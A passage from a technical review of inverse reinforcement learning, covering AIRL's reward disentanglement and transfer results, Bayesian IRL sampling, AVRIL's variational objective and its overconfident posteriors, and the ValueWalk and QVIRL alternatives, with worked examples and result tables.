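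When training succeeds, D is one half and f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s). For a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1, this is

log π_E(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where V(s) = log Σ_b exp(Q(s,b))

The Q-values here include future entropy bonuses. Q − V is the *advantage* of the action. If the Q-values are −2 for slow and −3 for fast, V is −1.69 and the advantages are −0.31 and −1.31, which are the logs of 73% and 27%.

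So training is left with a usable reward, but it contains no more information than a cloned policy. As Kang points out, this reward is the log of the expert's choice probabilities, which plain maximum likelihood also recovers. It ranks slow above fast but doesn't separate the immediate reward from what comes later.

### Why shaped rewards fail when the dynamics change

*Reward shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, where the *potential* Φ can be any function of the state. Over a whole trajectory, the amount added on arriving in a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the policy cannot affect. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and that no other addition is guaranteed to do so when the dynamics are unknown.

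The advantage is a shaped reward whose potential is V. It works well in the environment where the expert acted, but the shaping terms cancel only if s′ is the state the agent actually reaches. When this reward depends only on the state and action, it reflects where actions led in the expert's environment, so the terms may not cancel in an environment with different dynamics.

Fu and colleagues illustrate this with a three-state problem, which can be pictured as a hall with doors to two rooms. Door a leads to room A, where the reward is +1, and door b leads to room B, where it is −1. From either room, a robot returns to the hall. A shaped version of this reward pays +1 for choosing door a, −1 for choosing door b and nothing in the rooms. Both versions teach the robot to use door a. If the rooms are then swapped, so that door a leads to room B, a robot retrained on the original reward switches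 to door b, while one retrained on the shaped reward keeps entering room B through door a.

Economists call much the same model of behaviour *dynamic discrete choice*. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of both fields, finds a similar fault in GAIL, whose reward before convergence also depends on the training dynamics.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

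To isolate the reward, Fu and colleagues let the discriminator see the next state and restrict f to the form

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The term g is meant to learn the reward and h the potential. A new agent in a new environment trains on g alone.

Suppose that transitions are deterministic and the true reward R(s) depends only on the state. The advantage is then R(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), which has the required form, so g = R and h = V is one solution. Any other solution has h = V + Δ for some function Δ, and therefore

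g(s) = R(s) + Δ(s) − γΔ(s′)

The left side doesn't depend on s′, so Δ must be the same at every state that can follow s. Two states are *linked* if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The dynamics are *decomposable* if all states are linked. Δ is then a constant c, and g is the true reward plus (1 − γ)c.

The building with two doors isn't decomposable. The hall leads to both rooms, which links the rooms to each other, but the rooms lead only to the hall, so nothing links the hall to the rooms. With γ at one half, Δ could be 0 in the hall and 4 in both rooms. That makes g equal to −2 in the hall, 5 in room A and 3 in room B. A robot trained on this g behaves perfectly in the original building. In a new building, where the door to room A is locked and the robot may wait in the hall, it should wait, because it loses a point in room B.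 Under g, it loses 2 points for each step it waits, so it keeps visiting room B. There would have been no ambiguity if the original robot had also been able to wait in the hall. Fu and colleagues mention such self-transitions as one way to satisfy the decomposability condition.

They call a reward *disentangled* if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics considered, and they state two theorems about it:

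- If the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are decomposable, then any state-only reward that reproduces the optimal policy in the training environment is disentangled for all dynamics.
- A reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state.

If transitions are also deterministic and training reaches the best f, then g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals V plus a constant.

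These conditions are hard to meet. The icy lane is decomposable, but going slow and going fast on the same road earn different rewards, and its transitions are random. Even the leftover constant would matter there, because the trip can end. Adding 10 to every reward makes going fast the better choice, since time in the ditch then earns points too.

### Random transitions

Kang describes two separate problems that random transitions cause. At the optimum, f must equal log π_E(a|s), which doesn't depend on the next state s′, but g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) usually does. Going fast on the icy lane can end at home or in the ditch, so an exact fit would need h to be equal in both places, even though home is far better.

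Averaging over the possible next states removes this obstacle. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) builds a learned model of the dynamics into the shaping term and bounds the performance loss from errors in that model. Kang objects that such a repair makes the correct reward a possible solution but does not guarantee that it is the only solution. The reward can still be recovered only if constant potentials are the only ones with the same expected next value under every action.

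Zhang, Liu and colleagues (*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) propose replacing decomposability with the condition that the rank of P − I (its number of linearly independent rows) is one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the optimal policy. They give a three-state example in which all states are linked but this condition fails. The first and third states lead only to themselves, while the middle one leads to each of the three with equal probability.

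That example refutes the first theorem if the environment picks the destination from the middle state regardless of the action. The reward can't be recovered in that case, which the theorem covers because it doesn't assume deterministic transitions. If the three moves from the middle state are instead three different actions, Δ must be the same at all their destinations and the reward is recoverable.

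The rank condition is also insufficient, because averaging over actions hides the same distinction. For example, if there are two states and every action leads to either state with probability one half, the rank is 1, as required. But the actions have no effect, so the expert's choices carry no information about the reward and no method could recover it.

A follow-up paper, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), models unknown dynamics as a random matrix and shows that the rank condition holds with high probability when there are many states. It concludes that failures of transfer come from the reinforcement-learning algorithm used inside AIRL, not from AIRL's design. But if the rank condition isn't sufficient, showing that it usually holds doesn't support that conclusion.

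### The original experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small problems with 16 states, 4 actions, random transition matrices and a reward in only one state. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant. A version whose g could also depend on the action recovered a shaped advantage. Under new transition probabilities, the state-only reward led to optimal performance, while the action-dependent one did only slightly better than choosing at random.

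In a second test, a point had to travel around a wall to a goal. The way round was on the left during training and on the right in the test. Only agents trained on AIRL's state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The state-action rewards encouraged the old route, which the wall now blocked.

The third test changed the agent's body. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and then the experimenters shrank and disabled two of its legs. The disabled ant, retrained on AIRL's state-only reward, turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the intact ant had run sideways. It scored 130.3, against 315.5 for an ant trained on the true reward. GAIL's policy, transferred without further training, scored −58.8.

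The AIRL ant had two advantages over GAIL, a learned reward and the chance to practise with its new body, and the comparison does not separate them. A fairer test would have retrained an ant on GAIL's discriminator reward. The trajectory version of the method was also retrained, and it scored about −44 with or without the state-only restriction. In these control tasks, AIRL's g was also a linear function, which is a tighter restriction than the theorems require and may have helped.

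On standard imitation tasks, with no change of environment, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally. Each method had 50 demonstrations, and the scores are averages over five runs (higher is better):

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory version | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
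| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

Only the state-action version performs about as well as GAIL on every task, and the theorems don't cover it. The state-only version, designed for transfer, scores less than half as much on HalfCheetah. One likely reason is that rewards for simulated walking often depend on actions. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard walker task whose reward includes a penalty for control effort, which a function of the state alone can't represent in general.

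### Training new agents on the learned reward

A reward that transfers should at least be able to train a new agent in the environment it came from. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) tested this on the same kind of maze, comparing AIRL with rewards learned from numerical labels and from preferences between trajectories. New agents trained on each reward, and the table gives their average scores under the true reward over nine runs:

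| Reward used to train the new agent | Original maze | Changed maze |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from labels | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The policy trained alongside AIRL's state-only reward scored −5.43 in the original maze, close to the best possible. The learned reward was nearly useless for training a new policy even in that maze, so a change in dynamics can't explain the failure. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* suggests that the reward was reasonable on the steps the finished policy took, but not on the steps an untrained agent takes. Fu and colleagues had warned that, as the policy improves, the discriminator can lose the signal it gave to earlier, weaker policies, so they also trained it on samples from the previous 20 rounds. The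 maze results suggest that this precaution isn't always enough.

Zhang and colleagues blame the choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm. Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses old experience and adds an entropy bonus. They argue that using it inside AIRL leaves an extra term in the reward, γα E[log π(a′|s′)], where α is the weight on entropy. This term depends on the policy and therefore on the original dynamics. They recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), whose standard form has no entropy bonus, and training the new agent with SAC.

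The derivation assumes that the expert maximised reward alone while the learner also maximised entropy. If both maximise entropy, as in the theory behind AIRL, the extra term cancels, so it results from mismatched assumptions rather than a general defect of SAC. The experimental results are more persuasive. Across three transfers between mazes and two between ants, with five runs each, the recommended combination performed nearly as well as training on the true reward, while rewards learned with SAC transferred badly. Rewards saved at several late points in training worked about equally well. So AIRL's maze rewards can transfer, but success depends heavily on the implementation.

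Newer tests also give mixed results. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) trained poker agents on learned rewards and matched them against an opponent trained on the game's actual payouts. Over a million tournaments, the agent trained on AIRL's reward lost 693 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while one trained on a variant that adds supervised learning from the expert won 96 thousandths. On Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, AIRL's reward was heavily biased towards pushing right and did not favour leaving the engine off at any position or speed.

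Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, used real demonstrations from 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They divided the sea into hexagonal cells and let a ship move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. The moves are deterministic and the option to stay put links neighbouring cells, which satisfies two of AIRL's assumptions. They then froze each learned reward and trained new agents on it from scratch.

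A simplified AIRL that used the classifier's log-odds as the reward got agents to their destinations in 59.1% of episodes. This version doesn't separate g from h, so the theorems don't apply to it. Agents trained on a linear reward learned by an older method did worst.

The simplified AIRL also predicted the actions of unseen ships much better than the linear method, improving the likelihood by 50.9%. But the complete routes derived from its reward did not resemble the experts' because they were at least 12 times too long, while those from the linear reward were about three-quarters of the correct length.

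Another way to obtain a transferable reward is to observe the expert under more than one set of dynamics, which can remove ambiguity that a single environment leaves. The environments have to differ enough, however. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) constructs a case in which two environments formally suffice to identify the reward, yet a reward that nearly explains expert behaviour in both performs badly in a third. Because demonstrations take effort to collect, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives algorithms for choosing the dynamics under which to request them, with guarantees on how many are needed.

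## The reward as an encoded hidden variable

AIRL returns a single reward function and does not identify the others that would explain the demonstrations equally well. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a posterior over rewards, but this takes a lot of computation. Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL (approximate variational reward imitation learning), approximates this posterior with much less computation.

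### Why sampling rewards is slow

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the ambiguity with an expert who keeps returning to one particular state. From there, the expert's usual action leads at random back to the same state or on to either of two others. The expert may value the state itself, or may be coming back for another chance of reaching one of the other two. A posterior can give weight to all three explanations:

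p(R|D) ∝ p(R) ∏ exp(βQ_R(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ_R(s,b))

Here D is the set of demonstrations, the product runs over its state-action pairs, and Q_R is the optimal Q-function under the reward R. The transition probabilities do not depend on R, so they cancel.

The formula leaves out a normalising constant, which would require adding up the right-hand side over every possible reward. Ramachandran and Amir avoid computing it by using *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), a random walk that visits reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability. Each step compares just two reward functions, so the constant cancels. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, stores one reward per state and repeats three steps:

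1. Propose a small change to the current reward.
2. Find the Q-values of optimal behaviour under the proposed reward, and from them its posterior probability relative to the current reward's.
3. Move to the proposed reward if it is more probable. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.

The second step takes the most computation because each proposed reward defines a new reinforcement-learning problem. PolicyWalk reduces this work by using the fact that the Q-values are a linear function of the rewards while the optimal policy stays the same, so they can be updated quickly. When the optimal policy changes, the algorithm starts solving from the old one, which is usually close to the new one.

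Even so, sampling time rises steeply with the number of states. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) timed PolicyWalk on small grids where an agent moves from square to square. Because successive samples resemble each other, the researchers measured the time per *effective* sample, which counts only independent information. It was 0.86 seconds with 9 squares, 9 seconds with 36 and 246 seconds with 144. At the last rate, a thousand effective samples take almost three days. Sampling takes even longer for problems that need neural networks. Chan and van der Schaar point out that training a single deep Q-network can take hours, and sampling would repeat this thousands of times.

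Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps grows only with the square of the number of states. However, the proof assumes that the largest possible reward shrinks as states are added. They regard this as harmless because multiplying every reward by the same factor leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it does change the Boltzmann probabilities. With β fixed, an expert pursuing such tiny rewards would act almost at random, and raising β to compensate breaks the guarantee.

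Another of their results is more useful for AVRIL. For any fixed policy, total reward is linear in the reward function, so the policy's average performance over the posterior equals its performance under the posterior mean reward. The policy with the best average performance is therefore the one that is optimal for the posterior mean reward. A learner that needs only good average performance can use the mean alone, but a risk-averse learner also needs the rest of the posterior.

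### Replacing the solver with a second network

Chan and van der Schaar begin with the ELBO from the variational autoencoder, putting the demonstrations in the place of the image and the reward in the place of its code:

ELBO = E[log p(D|R)] − KL(q(R) ‖ p(R)), with R drawn from q

The encoder takes a state, or a state and an action, and outputs a mean μ and variance σ² for the reward there. The prior for each reward is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. For a single reward, the divergence from this prior has a simple formula:

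KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

The likelihood, log p(D|R), is much harder. Training the encoder on it would require drawing a reward from q, finding the Q-values for that reward and working out how they change with μ and σ. Finding the Q-values takes a whole reinforcement-learning run, possibly with thousands of updates, and the gradient would have to pass back through all of them. An autoencoder avoids this because its decoder turns a code into an image in one pass.

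AVRIL avoids the solver by training a second network, Q_θ, whose outputs define a Boltzmann policy π_θ. Chan and van der Schaar concede that this is "theoretically suspect", since Q-values belong to one reward and one set of them can't represent a distribution over rewards. They settle for a policy that reflects the expected reward. Ramachandran and Amir's result about the posterior mean only partly supports this approach, because AVRIL fits Q_θ to the expert's choices and never solves for the best policy under the mean reward.

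The two networks now need a link. Without one, Q_θ would learn by plain behaviour cloning and the encoder would simply return the prior. AVRIL provides the link through the implied reward, which takes one subtraction to compute. For each recorded state and action (s,a), followed by the recorded pair (s′,a′), Chan and van der Schaar require Q_θ(s,a) − γQ_θ(s′,a′) to be reasonably probable under the encoder's distribution. They then turn this constraint into a penalty with weight λ, which gives the final objective for one transition:

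F = log π_θ(a|s) − KL(q(R(s,a)) ‖ p(R(s,a))) + λ log q(Q_θ(s,a) − γQ_θ(s′,a′))

Training maximises the sum of F over all recorded transitions.

AVRIL takes the next state and action from the recording, so it needs neither a simulator nor a model of the dynamics. But the rewards it infers are noisy wherever outcomes are random. On the icy lane, going fast had a Q-value of −3 and a reward of −1. If the recorded driver got home, the implied reward is −3 − 0 = −3. If the car went into the ditch, where the Q-value was −10, the implied reward is −3 + ½ × 10 = 2. The car goes into the ditch four times in ten, so the implied rewards average to the actual reward of −1. However, the penalty also pushes the encoder to widen its variance until it covers both values, so part of the variance comes from the unpredictable ice rather than from uncertainty about the driver's preferences.

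### One objective and no game

Each training round computes F on a small batch of transitions, then takes one gradient step on both networks to increase it. The terms of F can conflict, since a policy that closely fits the expert's choices may imply rewards far from the prior, but both networks are trained to increase the sum of these terms.

The problem is still non-stationary for both networks. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024), which adapts AVRIL to language models, notes that ordinary reinforcement learning fits Q-values to a fixed reward, but AVRIL's reward keeps changing while Q_θ learns. The advantage over a game is only that a small enough step along the full gradient of F always improves the shared objective, whereas in GAIL a gain for the policy is a loss for the discriminator.

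A shared objective also needs a maximum, and F may not have one. The penalty contains the logarithm of a probability density, which grows without limit as the encoder concentrates on a single value. The KL term discourages this, but the penalty outweighs it when λ is above 1. An encoder flexible enough to match every implied reward could then raise F indefinitely by shrinking its variance towards zero. Stable training therefore depends partly on the choice of λ.

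### One transition, worked through

Take β = λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. In some recorded state, Q_θ outputs 1.386 for the action the expert took and 0 for the only alternative. Its output for the next recorded pair is 1.0. The encoder gives the reward a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.25. The quantities in F are then:

- **Action probabilities:** exp(1.386) = 4 and exp(0) = 1, so the policy chooses the expert's action with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. The log-likelihood is log 0.8 = −0.223.
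- **KL term:** ½(0.09 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.363.
- **Implied reward:** 1.386 − 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.486. Its log-density under the encoder's Gaussian is −0.295.

Together they give F = −0.223 − 0.363 − 0.295 = −0.881.

Now add 5 to every Q-value. The gap between the two actions is still 1.386, so the policy and its likelihood stay exactly the same, and behaviour cloning would have no reason to prefer either version. The implied reward, however, becomes 6.386 − 0.9 × 6.0 = 0.986, a rise of 0.5. AVRIL has to pay for this rise somewhere. If the encoder stays put, the penalty gets worse. If the encoder raises its mean by 0.5 to follow, the KL term gets worse:

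| Part of F | Original | Q-values raised by 5 | Encoder mean raised too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −0.223 | −0.223 | −0.223 |
| Minus KL | −0.363 | −0.363 | −0.638 |
| Penalty | −0.295 | −1.167 | −0.295 |
| Total F | −0.881 | −1.753 | −1.156 |

The Q-values of a cloned policy can vary more than they do in this example. Adding a different constant c(s) to the Q-values in each state leaves every action probability unchanged. It changes the implied reward by c(s) − γc(s′), which is a shaping term with potential −c. Cloning therefore determines the reward only up to shaping, and AVRIL uses its prior to choose among the possible rewards.

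The selection comes from the prior, not the demonstrations. When the encoder's mean equals the implied reward, as Chan and van der Schaar prove, the KL term adds half the square of the implied reward to the training loss, which pulls implied rewards towards zero. That is sensible for problems where most states matter little to the expert, for which Ramachandran and Amir recommend a Gaussian or Laplacian prior. It is less sensible on the icy lane, where the ditch's reward of −9 lies nine standard deviations from the prior mean.

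Without the KL term, the link between the networks would hardly constrain the policy, because every set of Q-values implies some reward and a flexible encoder could match it. The KL term pulls the reward towards zero, which makes the Q-value of one recorded step depend on the Q-value of the next. AVRIL therefore uses the order of events, which cloning ignores.

Chan and van der Schaar warn that if the encoder takes the action as input, so that the reward can depend on it, some information about later consequences leaks from the policy into the reward, which makes the policy worse. A state-only reward forces Q_θ to account for the dynamics. They also say, citing the AIRL paper, that a state-only reward is necessary and sufficient for separating the reward from the dynamics, but they omit the further conditions that the AIRL theorems require.

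### How much of an autoencoder remains

AVRIL's encoder takes the state of the road as input and returns the reward, in that state, of the driver it was trained on. It can handle a new state in one pass, but both networks have to be retrained for a new driver because the driver's behaviour isn't among the encoder's inputs. A true counterpart of the VAE's encoder would take a driver's trips as input and infer what that driver wants.

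Chan and van der Schaar describe the inference as amortised over the state space, which is accurate in the sense that one network replaces a separate mean and variance for every state. This makes large or continuous state spaces manageable, but it doesn't spread the computation for inference over many experts, as a VAE spreads it over many images.

The likelihood term also changes. In the ELBO it is an average over rewards drawn from q, whereas in F it is log π_θ(a|s), which contains no reward. AVRIL never draws a reward during training. The expert's actions influence the encoder only indirectly. They shape Q_θ, and the penalty then pulls the encoder towards the rewards that Q_θ implies. Chan and van der Schaar acknowledge that the policy doesn't decode any given reward, and say that it translates the whole reward posterior into actions, but this happens only during training, through the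 penalty.

The later *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) extends AVRIL to several kinds of human feedback and comes closer to a real autoencoder. When a person compares two trajectories, MAVRL draws a reward for each step from the encoder and adds these up along each trajectory. The larger the first total is relative to the second, the higher the probability that the person prefers the first trajectory. Here the sampled reward does enter the likelihood, and the gradient flows back through it to the encoder. For demonstrations, though, MAVRL still relies on a separate Q-network and AVRIL's penalty. Baur and colleagues report that learning from demonstrations requires a non-zero weight on this penalty, as one would expect if nothing else connects the expert's actions to the reward.

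F is also no longer an ELBO, because AVRIL replaces the average over rewards with a single set of Q-values and adds the penalty. Raising a true ELBO by adjusting q always brings q closer to the posterior, but raising F doesn't guarantee this. As noted earlier, F can grow without limit when λ is above 1, so it can't be a lower bound on the log-probability of a set of discrete actions, which is never above zero.

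A higher F therefore doesn't mean a better posterior. The encoder's variance describes the spread around the rewards implied by one set of Q-values, and leaves out uncertainty about the Q-values. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) tested AVRIL's distributions against a sampled posterior and found them overconfident. Even if its probabilistic interpretation fails, a regulariser can still improve the policy's predictions.

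### Predicting decisions in intensive care

Chan and van der Schaar's main test uses MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. Each step in the task is one day of a patient's stay in intensive care. In the two-action version, the policy chooses whether to put the patient on a ventilator. In the four-action version, it also chooses whether to give antibiotics.

All the methods compared work offline and use networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. RCAL is behaviour cloning with a penalty that pulls implied rewards towards zero. ValueDICE is an adversarial method adapted to recorded data. DSFN is an inverse reinforcement-learning method that returns a single reward and a policy, and EDM (energy-based distribution matching) is a specialised offline imitation method. Chan and van der Schaar also froze AVRIL's learned reward and used it to train a new policy, listed in the table as "AVRIL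 reward only".

The table gives three scores on decisions held out from training. *Accuracy* is the share of decisions predicted correctly. *AUC* is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. *Average precision* gives more weight to errors among the cases ranked highest.

| Method | Accuracy, 2 actions | AUC | Average precision | Accuracy, 4 actions | AUC | Average precision |
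|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.873 | 0.916 | 0.904 | 0.700 | 0.864 | 0.665 |
| ValueDICE | 0.879 | 0.915 | 0.904 | 0.710 | 0.863 | 0.675 |
| RCAL | 0.870 | 0.916 | 0.904 | 0.702 | 0.865 | 0.669 |
| DSFN | 0.869 | 0.905 | 0.885 | 0.683 | 0.856 | 0.670 |
| EDM | 0.882 | 0.920 | 0.909 | 0.716 | 0.873 | 0.682 |
| AVRIL reward only | 0.875 | 0.904 | 0.927 | 0.718 | 0.864 | 0.665 |
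| AVRIL | 0.891 | 0.917 | 0.940 | 0.754 | 0.884 | 0.708 |

With four actions, AVRIL leads on every measure, and its accuracy is 3.8 points above EDM's, a gap several times the reported error of either score. With two actions, EDM has the higher AUC, and AVRIL's 0.9-point lead in accuracy is smaller than the 1.1-point error on EDM's score.

AVRIL predicts better than cloning even though cloning trains directly on what the test measures, the probability of the clinicians' actions in states that clinicians encountered. AVRIL becomes cloning when λ is zero, so its better predictions on new patients presumably come from the link to the reward acting as a regulariser. Pulling the reward towards zero can't be the whole explanation, because RCAL does that too and predicts no better than cloning. Chan and van der Schaar didn't test which of the other differences between AVRIL and RCAL is responsible.

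The policy trained on the frozen reward is more accurate than cloning but does worse than AVRIL on every measure. The reward evidently contains information about what clinicians do. The result is weaker evidence that the reward describes what they value, because a shaped reward, or one that encodes part of the policy, would also predict their actions.

The scores measure agreement with clinicians, not whether patients recovered. They also don't measure compounding error, because the policy makes each prediction from a state in the hospital's records, never from one produced by its own earlier decisions.

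### Letting the policy act

Three simulated tasks do test how the policy performs when its own actions determine what happens next: CartPole, Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum) and LunarLander (landing a spacecraft). Chan and van der Schaar trained each method on between 1 and 15 trajectories, keeping only every 20th step, or every 5th for LunarLander. They then ran each policy for 300 episodes and repeated the whole process ten times. AVRIL reached the demonstrator's level on all three tasks, but some of the specialised offline methods needed fewer demonstrations to do so.

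Bajgar and colleagues used the same tasks to evaluate ValueWalk, an MCMC method. It samples Q-values and computes the rewards they imply, which avoids solving a reinforcement-learning problem for every sample. ValueWalk reached near-expert scores with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, but it took 2 to 19 hours to train, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

A further test measured how well each method predicted the actions in 100 new expert trajectories. After one LunarLander demonstration, AVRIL's average log-probability for the expert's action was about −10. Assigning equal probability to the four actions would have scored −1.4. AVRIL therefore often put high probability on the wrong action, an error that a Bayesian method should avoid with so little data. Its predictions also tended to become less certain with more demonstrations, while ValueWalk's became more certain.

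In the 2026 experiments, Bajgar and colleagues found that AVRIL again matched the expert on LunarLander with 15 trajectories, and on a highway-driving simulator with 3. They then tried two Atari games, with raw pixels as input and 20 expert trajectories. The comparison includes IQ-Learn, which learns Q-values without an adversary or a posterior, and their own method QVIRL, which infers a distribution over Q-values. The table shows average game scores with their standard errors:

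| Method | Pong | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 19.1 ± 0.8 | 597 ± 48 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 ± 0.2 | 740 ± 31 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 ± 9.7 | 658 ± 34 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 ± 0.6 | 701 ± 42 |

On Space Invaders, AVRIL scored slightly higher than cloning, but the difference was within the margin of error. On Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, it lost on average, while the other three methods won almost every point. Its large standard error there indicates that some training runs went far better than others, so AVRIL can be unreliable even without min-max training.

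AVRIL nonetheless gave the expert's held-out Pong actions a higher average log-likelihood than cloning did, −8.8 against −14.8, although its figure varied considerably between runs. Its better predictions in the expert's states did not produce better play. This is a reason for caution about the intensive-care results, where prediction was the only test available.

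## Correcting the inferred distribution over rewards

AVRIL's main attraction over behaviour cloning is that it returns a distribution over rewards, but game scores and predicted actions don't show whether that distribution is accurate. Checking this requires comparing it with the true posterior. In 2024, Bajgar and colleagues built ValueWalk, a sampler that can supply the true posterior in small problems, and found that AVRIL's distribution was far too narrow. In 2026, they proposed QVIRL, a variational replacement.

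### Sampling Q-values instead of rewards

PolicyWalk, the older sampler, proposes a reward and then has to find the matching *optimal* Q-values, Q*, which assume the best possible behaviour after the present action. They satisfy

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q*(s′,a′)]

If R is known and Q* isn't, the unknown appears on both sides and inside a maximum. An algorithm has to start from a guess and apply the equation again and again until the values settle. In the other direction, a single subtraction is enough:

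R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ E[max over a′ of Q*(s′,a′)]

ValueWalk therefore proposes Q-values and computes the rewards from them. The sampler accepts or rejects each proposal using the product of the prior probability of the rewards, the probability of the expert's actions given the Q-values, and a correction factor for the change of variables from rewards to Q-values. Leaving out the correction made no significant difference in practice.

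Every step has a simple gradient, so ValueWalk can use *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC), which follows the gradient to propose values that are far away but still probable. To separate this benefit from that of working with Q-values, Bajgar and colleagues also gave PolicyWalk an HMC sampler. The table shows the seconds each method needed per effective sample:

| Method | 9 squares | 36 squares | 144 squares |
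|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with HMC | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, HMC made PolicyWalk 13 times faster, and sampling Q-values instead of rewards, as ValueWalk does, made sampling another 24 times faster. On the smallest grid, samples from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk showed no significant difference for any of the nine rewards, as expected if both methods sample from the true posterior. ValueWalk is less reliable as a reference in continuous environments, where it has to approximate the average over next states.

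### How narrow AVRIL's distribution is

The nine-square grid has a goal worth 10 in one corner, where the episode ends, and an obstacle worth −30 next to it. The expert provided 50 steps of demonstrations. In ValueWalk's samples, the goal's reward was sometimes positive and sometimes mildly negative. Both are reasonable, since an expert who heads for the goal may want its reward or may only want to end the episode. The samples with a negative reward at the goal also had negative rewards elsewhere.

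AVRIL's distributions were much narrower for some squares, and they gave the actual rewards of the goal and the obstacle extremely low probability. Bajgar and colleagues attribute this to AVRIL using a single set of Q-values, when other sets could explain the same choices and would imply different rewards.

AVRIL also rated the obstacle no worse than most other squares, because the expert never entered it. Giving AVRIL the dynamics corrected this second fault. ValueWalk would have the same fault without the dynamics, so the fault comes from the offline setting, not the variational approximation.

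AVRIL's standard deviations may still rank states correctly by uncertainty, even if their sizes are wrong. On a small grid of their own, Chan and van der Schaar found that the standard deviation was highest in states the expert had rarely visited.

### The weight that sets the variance

AVRIL's results also depend heavily on λ, the weight of the penalty that links the Q-values to the reward. The objective shows why. With a prior variance of 1, and with the implied reward equal to the encoder's mean, the terms that contain the encoder's variance σ² are

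−½(σ² − log σ²) − ½λ log σ²

This expression is largest at σ² = 1 − λ. A λ near zero therefore keeps the variance close to the prior's, while a λ of 1 or more shrinks it to zero. This best variance doesn't depend on the demonstrations. Recording the same transition a thousand times multiplies both terms by a thousand and leaves it unchanged, although a true posterior would become narrower. Differences between implied rewards and the encoder's mean do widen the variance, but they can come from random transitions, as on the icy lane.

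Bajgar and colleagues observed both extremes on another nine-square grid, with a goal reward of 100. With λ at 0.1, AVRIL's inferred distribution was almost the same as the prior. With λ at 0.2, its standard deviation was below 0.2 in five squares where it should have been between 40 and 64. With λ at 0.5, the standard deviation was below 0.001 in eight squares.

The collapse comes well before λ reaches 1, possibly because of how the researchers adapted AVRIL to use the dynamics. Each square has one reward but five actions. If the objective counts the penalty once per action and the divergence from the prior once per square, as in their 2024 version, the optimal variance is 1 − 5λ, which reaches zero at λ = 0.2.

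Chan and van der Schaar give no advice on choosing λ. Cai and Yuan (2026), who adopted AVRIL's objective, ran into the same difficulty as Bajgar and colleagues, who have a rival method to promote. *X-KD* uses the objective for *distillation*, which trains a small language model to imitate a larger one. On a news summarisation task, performance rose as λ increased from 0 to 0.001 but was lower again at 0.002. Cai and Yuan acknowledge this sensitivity as a limitation.

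Their best λ is so small that, by the formula above, the reward distribution would barely move from the prior. A λ that works well for the policy can therefore leave the reward distribution almost uninformative. The gain was also small, with their main variant's score for overlap with reference summaries rising from 13.62 to 13.81.

### A distribution over Q-values

QVIRL, like AVRIL, fits Gaussian distributions by gradient steps, which is much faster than sampling. But QVIRL's distribution is over the optimal Q-values, and the rewards follow from the Bellman equation. QVIRL has no separate reward network, so it needs no penalty to keep rewards and Q-values consistent.

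For each state-action pair, a neural network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and an *embedding*, which is a short list of numbers. Two pairs with similar embeddings have strongly correlated Q-values:

Cov(Q₁, Q₂) = σ₁ σ₂ k(e₁, e₂)

The *kernel* k equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart.
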